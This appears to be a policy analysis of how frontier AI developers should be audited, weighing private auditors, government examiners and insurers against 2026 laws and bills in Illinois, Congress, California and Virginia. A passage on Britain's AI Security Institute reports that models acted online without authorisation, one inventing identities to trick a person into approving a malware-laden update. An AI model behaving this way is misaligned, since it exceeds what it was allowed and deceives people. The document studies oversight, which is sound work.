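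OpenAI's position shifted somewhat over the summer. In July, its chief global affairs officer argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that states shouldn't carry out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts could handle better. In September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he endorsed two California bills on independent assessors and AI auditors, explaining that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also called for governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but didn't propose an agency with the power to stop a company that failed to meet them.

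Neither company asks for the legal protection at the centre of Ball's plan. Anthropic says that compliance with a federal system shouldn't by itself protect a developer from lawsuits, and OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors". Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They would instead start by having government buy AI for sensitive uses, such as health and defence, only from audited developers. They admit that this would miss the developers that don't sell to government.

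### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee private auditors, help new ones get started, and assign them to developers. Industry would pay for the system through opt-in fees. Auditors would have much less reason to please developers, because developers couldn't reward them with next year's contract.

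The Federation also makes a legal argument for the proposal. It says recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies and left them more exposed to party politics. It cites *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. The Federation would therefore have agencies oversee private experts.

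This only partly solves the problem, because the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body. A politicised clearinghouse could send lenient auditors to favoured companies and hostile ones to their rivals. Random assignment among qualified auditors would make that harder. The opt-in fee is another weakness, since a developer that expects a bad report has the least reason to join.

CDT, the civil-rights group, lists eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The warning also applies to the companies' plans. Anthropic's evaluators would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss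 of control over AI, and automated research that could make those dangers worse, but they wouldn't examine why a hiring system had rejected someone.

### Building a regulator and an audit industry at once

Supervised auditing requires two new institutions, while direct regulation requires one. The public body would also need much of the expertise that governments supposedly lack, as it would in a regulatory market.

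Both the private auditors and the public body that would supervise them are currently weak. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models by either CAISI or IVOs, and says that both routes depend on a properly funded CAISI, which is now short of staff and money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, objects that the plan's audits and risk evaluations rely on methods that don't yet exist. OpenAI's suggestion that CAISI take on new duties gradually doesn't supply those methods. Panellists at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* said that independent assessors already exist but have far too few resources.

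Supervising the auditors of frontier AI developers might take nearly as much effort as inspecting the developers directly. A public body normally saves effort by checking only a sample of audits. If a thousand companies each had an annual audit, it could repeat twenty and still learn a good deal about the auditors. With six frontier developers, repeating two audits would mean redoing a third of the work, and the public body would still need specialists in fields from biology to computer security.

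But money shouldn't be the main obstacle. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research and development, a $1 million audit would equal 0.1% of that budget. Skilled people are scarcer, but private auditors and a nonprofit overseer could pay them more than government could. Brundage and colleagues would also train academic researchers to do audits part-time. Some duplication is useful, because a second institution with different incentives may catch what the first one misses or ignores.

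The reply is weaker on timing. Brundage and colleagues expect that an overseer with real enforcement powers could take a while to create, because it needs new laws. Until then, private auditors would work without a public overseer, which Brundage and colleagues themselves consider inadequate. They would rely instead on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on published reviews of auditors' work. For the next few years, the practical alternative to lightly supervised private audits may be a small government testing body like CAISI, which already exists.

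## The case against: government inspectors or insurers instead

A public body that supervises private auditors has to understand frontier AI well enough to judge their work, so some critics conclude that it should examine the most dangerous systems itself. Others would keep private examiners but give the job to insurers, who would have to pay when they misjudged a risk. Both proposals respond to a weakness in private auditing, where an auditor that wrongly clears a dangerous model usually keeps its fee.

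### When governments do their own auditing

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to find out why governments audit some industries themselves and leave others largely to private firms. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, the risk of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, on the power grid and among defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms. For each regime, they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

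They then scored conditions in each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), using rough proxies. For uncertainty about risks, they used the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft. For the rarity of auditors' skills, they used salaries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, compliance was costly to verify, and the auditor had to see sensitive information. Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the market, since fewer companies need fewer audits.

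Stein and colleagues also counted the public staff involved in several regimes and scaled the numbers to the American AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion.

| Regime | Average score | Public auditing staff | Staff if scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
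| Cybersecurity on the power grid | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | | Hundreds, by their estimate |

AI's score would range from close to that of financial securities, which need few public auditors, to above that of nuclear cybersecurity. The comparison therefore can't settle the argument for someone who doubts AI is especially dangerous. It also describes what governments have chosen to do, and Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure whether the audits worked.

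They recommend that public bodies or their appointed experts take part directly in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the tests need access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

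The staff estimate is less reliable than the recommendation. The largest figure in the table comes from multiplying a team of 40 by at least 31, and the AI industry has grown a great deal since 2024. The assumption that examining a model for a single threat could take up to 12 people is more useful. A government that examined one model from each of six developers for four threats at the same time would need up to 288 examiners. That is a large team for a new agency, but far smaller than the 1,800 people in the aviation regime.

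### Powers, secrets and accountability

A private auditor normally sees only what its contract with the developer allows. A legislature can give a government inspection agency the power to demand records, question staff, and stop a release when it finds a danger. It could give private auditors a right of access too, but it would probably hesitate to let a private firm shut down a product.

Secrecy is a stronger argument for public examiners in some fields than in others. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, an examiner may need classified knowledge of which steps are hard. The test results are also dangerous, because they can show other people how to misuse the model. Stein and colleagues add that leaked tests could end up in a model's training data, which would spoil them for later use. Government can give private auditors security clearances,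 but each additional firm that holds the material adds to the risk of a leak. An audit of whether managers followed their own release procedure, for example, raises none of these concerns.

Critics also question who private evaluators answer to. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the ties between members of the AI Evaluator Forum, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman notes that the forum's idea of having evaluators work inside AI companies resembles the use of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors, however, work for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A past job at OpenAI doesn't prove bias, and a public agency would want to hire many of the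 same people. But citizens can press elected officials to replace the head of an agency, which they can't do with a charity's board.

The order in which institutions develop may also matter. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity first learned from continued access to companies' information. This helped them write more standardized guidelines, after which private auditors could take over some of the work. If AI oversight started with private auditors, government would be licensing firms to do a job it had never learned to do, and the firms might keep the most useful lessons to themselves.

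### What public examiners do now

Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can do technically demanding work and publish results that embarrass leading companies. In August 2026 it published results from 122 safety tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 10 of the tests, a model did things on the open internet that nobody had authorised. One model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update containing hidden malware. These details appear in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report that Fathom sponsored.

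The American body, CAISI, is in worse shape. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still works on tests with private partners. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale AI's partnership with CAISSI.

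Supporters of private auditing can cite CAISI as evidence that governments don't sustain such bodies. Congress could change this. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but committee approval alone doesn't provide any money.

### Hiring, capture and political misuse

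Critics of public examiners usually object that AI companies pay far more than governments do. Stein and colleagues partly agree. They rate public bodies' resources as inflexible, and suggest supplementing the public budget with industry fees and keeping a pool of outside experts on call. Britain's results suggest that a government can recruit enough good people to find serious problems. CAISI's troubles seem to come at least as much from politics and money as from a shortage of applicants.

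Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to rule out. Public examiners would depend on a few developers for access and technical explanations, and perhaps for their next jobs. Stein and colleagues suggest that testing teams might include senior people from the developer. This could help the examiners understand a complicated system, but it would also let the developer shape what they look for. Still, an agency that gives a company a failing result doesn't risk losing income, as an auditor paid by that company does.

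Political misuse is the most serious of the three objections, and events in 2026 illustrate the danger. In June the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw the models, its two most advanced, on June 12, and they returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order in June had called for a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November, staff at CAISI were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

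The government may have had good reasons for restricting the models, but when officials keep the criteria secret, the public can't tell whether they apply them equally to companies they favour and companies they dislike. Suspicion of favouritism is harder to dispel when the examiner answers to the White House, even informally.

Replacing public examiners with private ones wouldn't remove the danger of political misuse, because the Commerce Department would keep its export controls. An administration could also threaten to revoke the licence of an auditor whose findings it disliked. More promising safeguards are publishing the tests, allowing appeals to the courts, and separating the officials who examine models from those who can block them. Congress could also protect the examiners' leaders from dismissal, though recent Supreme Court decisions may have made that harder. The risk of misuse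 is a good reason to keep some private auditors alongside the public ones, since a developer could then use independent findings to challenge a politically motivated order.

### Making the examiner pay for mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, shares the doubts about government expertise but thinks IVOs have the wrong incentives. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil argues that developers would choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, so competition would reward leniency. Weil adds that a government with enough expertise and independence to catch lax IVOs would have much less reason to use them.

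Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays the people a policyholder harms when the policyholder is legally responsible. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and puts the chance of a full payout at 1% a year. The insurer expects to pay out an average of $10 million a year, so it might charge $15 million. If a more careful examination would have found a 3% chance, the average payout is $30 million and the insurer loses $15 million a year. An insurer that overestimates the risk charges too much and loses the customer to a rival.

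Weil thinks Underwriters Laboratories, a favourite example of private certification, supports his view. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical hazards. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, which is much less true of frontier AI.

Under Weil's plan, an insurer would examine a developer before selling it a policy, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator. It would look at the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer deployed its models. It would charge more where the evidence was thin, which would give developers a reason to be open. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would keep monitoring throughout, and could require the developer to fix a weakness to stay covered.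 A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would require a new assessment.

Government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil says neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe, but this seems optimistic. Insurers write exclusions into their policies, and an insurer that excluded AI-assisted cyberattacks would have no reason to examine that risk, so the law would have to say which harms a policy must cover. To set the minimum amount, officials would probably also need some view of how much damage AI might do.

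The plan also needs courts to hold developers liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their risks without that liability. Compulsory insurance therefore fits badly with Ball's safe harbour, which would remove many of the claims an insurer might have to pay. But Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that broader liability may make customers pay twice to cover the same injury, because many victims already have health or other insurance. This is a stronger objection to strict liability for ordinary injuries than for disasters whose losses exceed most people's own cover.

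### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can lose no more than its policy limit or its total assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, while the insurer's is $1 million. The insurer has little more reason than an ordinary auditor to investigate the risk of the other 99% of the damage.

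Weil accepts this, noting that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could cover. For extreme risks he would keep targeted public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. Frontier developers might also have to share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as nuclear operators do. He adds that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, also make catastrophes less likely. This is convincing for security failures but less so for biological weapons, because an insurer could pay claims over chatbots and hacking for years without learning whether a model's biology safeguards work.

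Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors earn high interest on the cash they put up but lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) assumes that AI bonds would lose an average of 2% of their value a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, Reti and Weil estimate that investors would want four to six times the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bonds' value a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion, but even $5 billion is about 0.03% of the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Each developer's payment would also depend on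 an index of its safety practices, built from independent evaluations, so the scheme would still need trustworthy auditors.

Another possibility is a government programme. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee on each large training run, priced according to risk and based on the effective computing power used. Developers would pay before anything went wrong, but if the fee depended on computing power alone, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one for a run of the same size.

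### Insurers' retreat from AI

Weil's plan also assumes that insurers will sell the cover, but in 2026 many were trying to avoid doing so. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied to state regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies, according to CSIS, and regulators approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business might lose its cover just because someone suing it mentioned AI.

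Insurers have two main reasons to be wary of covering AI. They can't easily see how a customer uses it, so careless customers may buy the most insurance. They also fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at the same time. An insurer normally survives a fire at one warehouse because its other customers' warehouses don't burn down that day, but it loses that protection if all of its customers rely on the same AI model.

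Most of these exclusions concern ordinary businesses that use AI. Specialist insurers that cover such use offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Weil's plan concerns the companies that build AI, but they can't buy enough cover either. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

The retreat may not last. CSIS reports that the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks after insurers removed them from general policies. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature. If Congress made insurance compulsory before anyone would sell it, the law would in effect ban frontier development until insurers chose to offer cover. Weil says that a developer that can't afford its premium ought to slow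 down. That is reasonable when the premium reflects the danger, but an insurer may also refuse cover because it doesn't understand the risk. CSIS concedes that insurers are "neither democratically accountable nor required to weigh public interests".

A large developer might respond by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. This could satisfy a poorly written law while leaving the developer to judge its own risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, would prefer a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies own together. Each company would share the others' losses and so have a reason to watch its rivals. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce safety standards and review incidents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting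 Company (AIUC), which Dattani co-founded, so both have a commercial interest in AI insurance. With a mutual, the AI industry would be examining itself, and the members might agree to tolerate a risk that fell mainly on outsiders.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of Weil's central claim, because its sellers have had money at stake for more than two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to cyberattacks. Most companies didn't have to report attacks, so insurers lacked data on how often they happened and what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. After an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

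Insurers mostly assessed customers with questionnaires, which often didn't show whether a company had set up its protections properly. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Many kept using questionnaires because they feared that a more intrusive check would send customers to a competitor. Weil expects much the same pressure to corrupt IVOs, and having to pay claims didn't free insurers from it.

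Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also notes that cyber insurance is profitable even with crude pricing, and that such pricing still discourages risky activity because premiums rise with its scale. But that profitability weakens the case for insurers as examiners, because an insurer with thousands of customers can make money by estimating their average risk correctly, without finding out which ones are careful.

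There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer couldn't rely on averages in the same way. It would have more reason to inspect each company closely, but much less experience on which to base its prices. Trout argues that cheap tests can supply some of the missing evidence, because examiners can deliberately attack an AI model instead of waiting for an accident. An insurer would still need someone competent to design and run those tests, so CSIS wants governments to license IVOs whose findings insurers can trust. That conclusion suits its sponsor, Fathom, but it follows from the insurers' own complaint that they can't see what they are insuring.

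The insurer could choose and pay the IVO instead of the developer. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but insurers would still lack the data they need. Schwarcz and Wolff want government to require companies to report AI risks and incidents, and they argue that cyber insurers would know far more today if a similar rule had existed 20 years ago.

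## What American laws and bills of 2026 require of AI auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will soon require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, much as Schwarcz and Wolff recommend. The largest developers will also have to hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York had already passed similar laws, but neither requires an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

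### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

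Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

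The Act doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. It also doesn't require the auditor's staff to wait before taking jobs with the developer, or the developer to change auditors after a few years. But the audit report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, so readers can judge some of these risks themselves.

The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

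Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if those officials ask for the report, the audit provisions entitle them only to a version with the permitted redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But an enforcement agency should be entitled to the full report of a compulsory audit, without having to rely on luck or a lawsuit to get it.

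The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit or to follow the framework is a violation. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer's first audit might cost as much as the fine for skipping it. Bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine does.

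The Act's penalties apply to developers, not auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. But Illinois has so far created no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors' work.

### Following a safety plan and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit is almost entirely a check on whether the developer follows it. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law doesn't specify how low a threshold should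 be or how well a safeguard should work.

Suppose two developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons before each release. One promises a day of testing in its framework and completes it, so it can receive a clean report. The other promises a month but stops after three weeks, so the auditor may have to record a material deviation, even though this developer tested for much longer. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, although critics can read the published frameworks and complain about weak ones.

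The assessment of internal controls goes somewhat further and requires judgement. An auditor might report, for example, that the safety staff have too little authority to make the company follow its own plan. But the auditor is still assessing whether the company can keep its promises, not whether those promises would prevent a catastrophe.

An auditor checking compliance can establish from records and interviews whether a test took place, without deciding how much danger is acceptable. Compliance checks also discourage companies from announcing safety policies and then ignoring them. But people who hear that a developer has "passed an independent safety audit" may assume that the auditor found its models safe.

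### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would require both kinds of audit. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A developer is large if over the past three years it earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is very large if it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore avoid the Illinois audit but still have to undergo the federal one.

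Every large developer would need an annual audit of compliance with its own framework. The wording is nearly the same as in Illinois, with the same rules on competence, financial interests and pay. The auditor's access would be wider, because the bill mentions staff and systems as well as documents. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Strong requirements would prevent a developer from passing the audit by promising very little.

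Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. This duty would extend to models used only inside the company. It would start a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO able to take on a client, so it would never start if nobody qualified for a licence.

To judge adequacy, the IVO must apply the bill's definition of "acceptable", under which safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes on simple arithmetic, even if a $10 million repair would halve the danger. An IVO could weigh catastrophes more heavily, since the bill doesn't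 prescribe a formula. But the IVO would still have to estimate the model's economic benefits, a task that has little to do with finding out whether the model helps people make weapons.

This test may be the bill's weakest part. Congress would leave a political decision about acceptable danger partly to private firms and the official who licenses them. Hadfield and Clark call this kind of problem a democratic deficit. A requirement to remove any serious danger when the cost is reasonable would be easier to apply, and would cover the $10 million repair.

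At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. Officials could also read the unredacted version and supporting materials. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The developer generally wouldn't have to follow the recommendations, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

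An IVO that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could preliminarily suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. After a written finding, the Secretary could suspend it for 90 days at a time, subject to court review. Unlike Illinois, the federal government could stop a dangerous release, and public officials would make that decision.

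Under the same provision, federal agencies and the president could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would make it harder for the government to repeat its unexplained June restrictions on Anthropic's models, unless it gave a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

### Getting and losing a licence

To become an IVO, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks could advise on the decision.

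Several findings would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading, or the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence.
- Advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill.
- Models it verified turn out not to have acceptable safeguards.

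In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. It might also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, including many of little use.

Revocation would be less automatic than it looks, because the Under Secretary would first have to discover that an IVO had missed a danger, which is hard if no disaster has happened. The bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. These could serve as back-checks, which are repeat inspections that test whether the first auditor reported truthfully. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of them or require a different IVO to do them.

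### Conflicts of interest and lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the independence rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Those rules would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and to examine the independence of their own staff and leaders. The official in charge of each assessment would sign a statement that the IVO had no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them. The bill itself doesn't settle whether an IVO could depend on one client for most of its income, or whether its staff could own shares in AI companies.

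The developer would still hire the IVO. Few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so losing a single client could hurt an IVO badly. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on threats to IVOs' independence. Random assignment, which Anthropic and the Federation of American Scientists have suggested, would address the problem more directly.

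IVOs would also have broad protection from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Only people who suffered serious physical injury, or the representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost a business in an AI-assisted cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if it had deliberately lied. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take on work in which one mistake could lead to billions of dollars in claims. But this protection is the opposite of Weil's plan, under which an examiner that misjudges a risk pays for it. The threat of losing a licence, and with it future income, would be almost the only incentive for IVOs to be careful and honest.

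The bill gives developers no similar immunity. It forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything in a report and would make doing so grounds for revocation, but sets no fines.

### Federal law against state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lists the Illinois law and the California and New York frontier laws among the clause's targets. The clause has no end date. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, which also included IVOs, would have restricted state laws for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

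For large developers this exchange looks reasonable, because the federal compliance audit would be at least as demanding as the one in Illinois. The federal fines could be much larger, reaching $1 million a day for a violation. But the state duties might end before the federal ones begin, because a new official must first write regulations. The bill gives developers up to a year after it becomes law to have the first compliance audit, and longer for the IVO assessment.

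Illinois offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate audits. State officials can designate a federal law that has equivalent or stricter requirements, including for independent audits, and developers can then comply with that law instead.

### What SB 813 lost

California began with a bill close to Fathom's model and ended with much less. The original bill would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Each organization would have needed a plan for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models acting on their own. It could then have certified AI models and applications, and revoked certification from those that fell short.

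If a certified model or application injured someone, a court would have applied a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. This protection was weaker than the immunity Ball proposed, but it would have given developers a clear reason to seek a certificate.

The legislature removed that presumption when it rewrote the bill around a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would have designated IVOs instead of the attorney general doing so. A later version also directed the commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. In June 2026 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they were amending SB 813 and her bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, to work together (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). The commission was then removed from SB 813 too,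 along with the state standards.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September. By the start of 2028, the existing Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate IVOs with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It will convene working groups to help identify standards and report their findings to the legislature. Designated IVOs will report to the agency and legislature every year. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

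Dropping the legal presumption was sensible while nobody could say what a certificate would prove, because victims would have had to overcome a private firm's opinion based on tests the state had not approved. The loss of state standards is more damaging, since two IVOs could use quite different tests and customers would struggle to compare them. Without a legal reward or a duty to hire an IVO, the scheme depends on customers, insurers or other laws to create demand.

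### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must supply specified information and pay an annual fee to register. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

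Registration falls between accreditation and a simple list. The agency can exclude auditors who break the rules, but registration does not test their skill in examining AI. The independence rules became weaker as the bill advanced. An early version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company while working on the audit. It also bans audits by anyone with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That could cover some recent employees, but it leaves more room for argument than a fixed period.

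Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, California's Board of Accountancy investigates. The exemption avoids duplicate regulation, but a board that specializes in accounting may know little about how to test a model for cyberattacks properly.

Business opponents of state IVO rules argue that the rules are premature, and the technical evidence partly supports this objection. CDT reports little agreement about what the key AI risks are or how they might arise, and says assessors find it hard to predict how people will use a system in different settings. This is a good reason not to give certificates much legal weight yet, but a weaker reason to oppose a register of auditors or working groups on standards, since somebody has to develop the methods before they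 can mature.

### Virginia, Connecticut and the White House accord

Virginia's legislature took the objection more seriously. Under the original bill, IVOs would have applied to the state's information technology agency for licences, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* instead directs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, how people currently judge whether safeguards work, and what a scheme would cost. If it favours a framework, it must also consider whether a state agency could run a licensing system. The law set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the commission's report.

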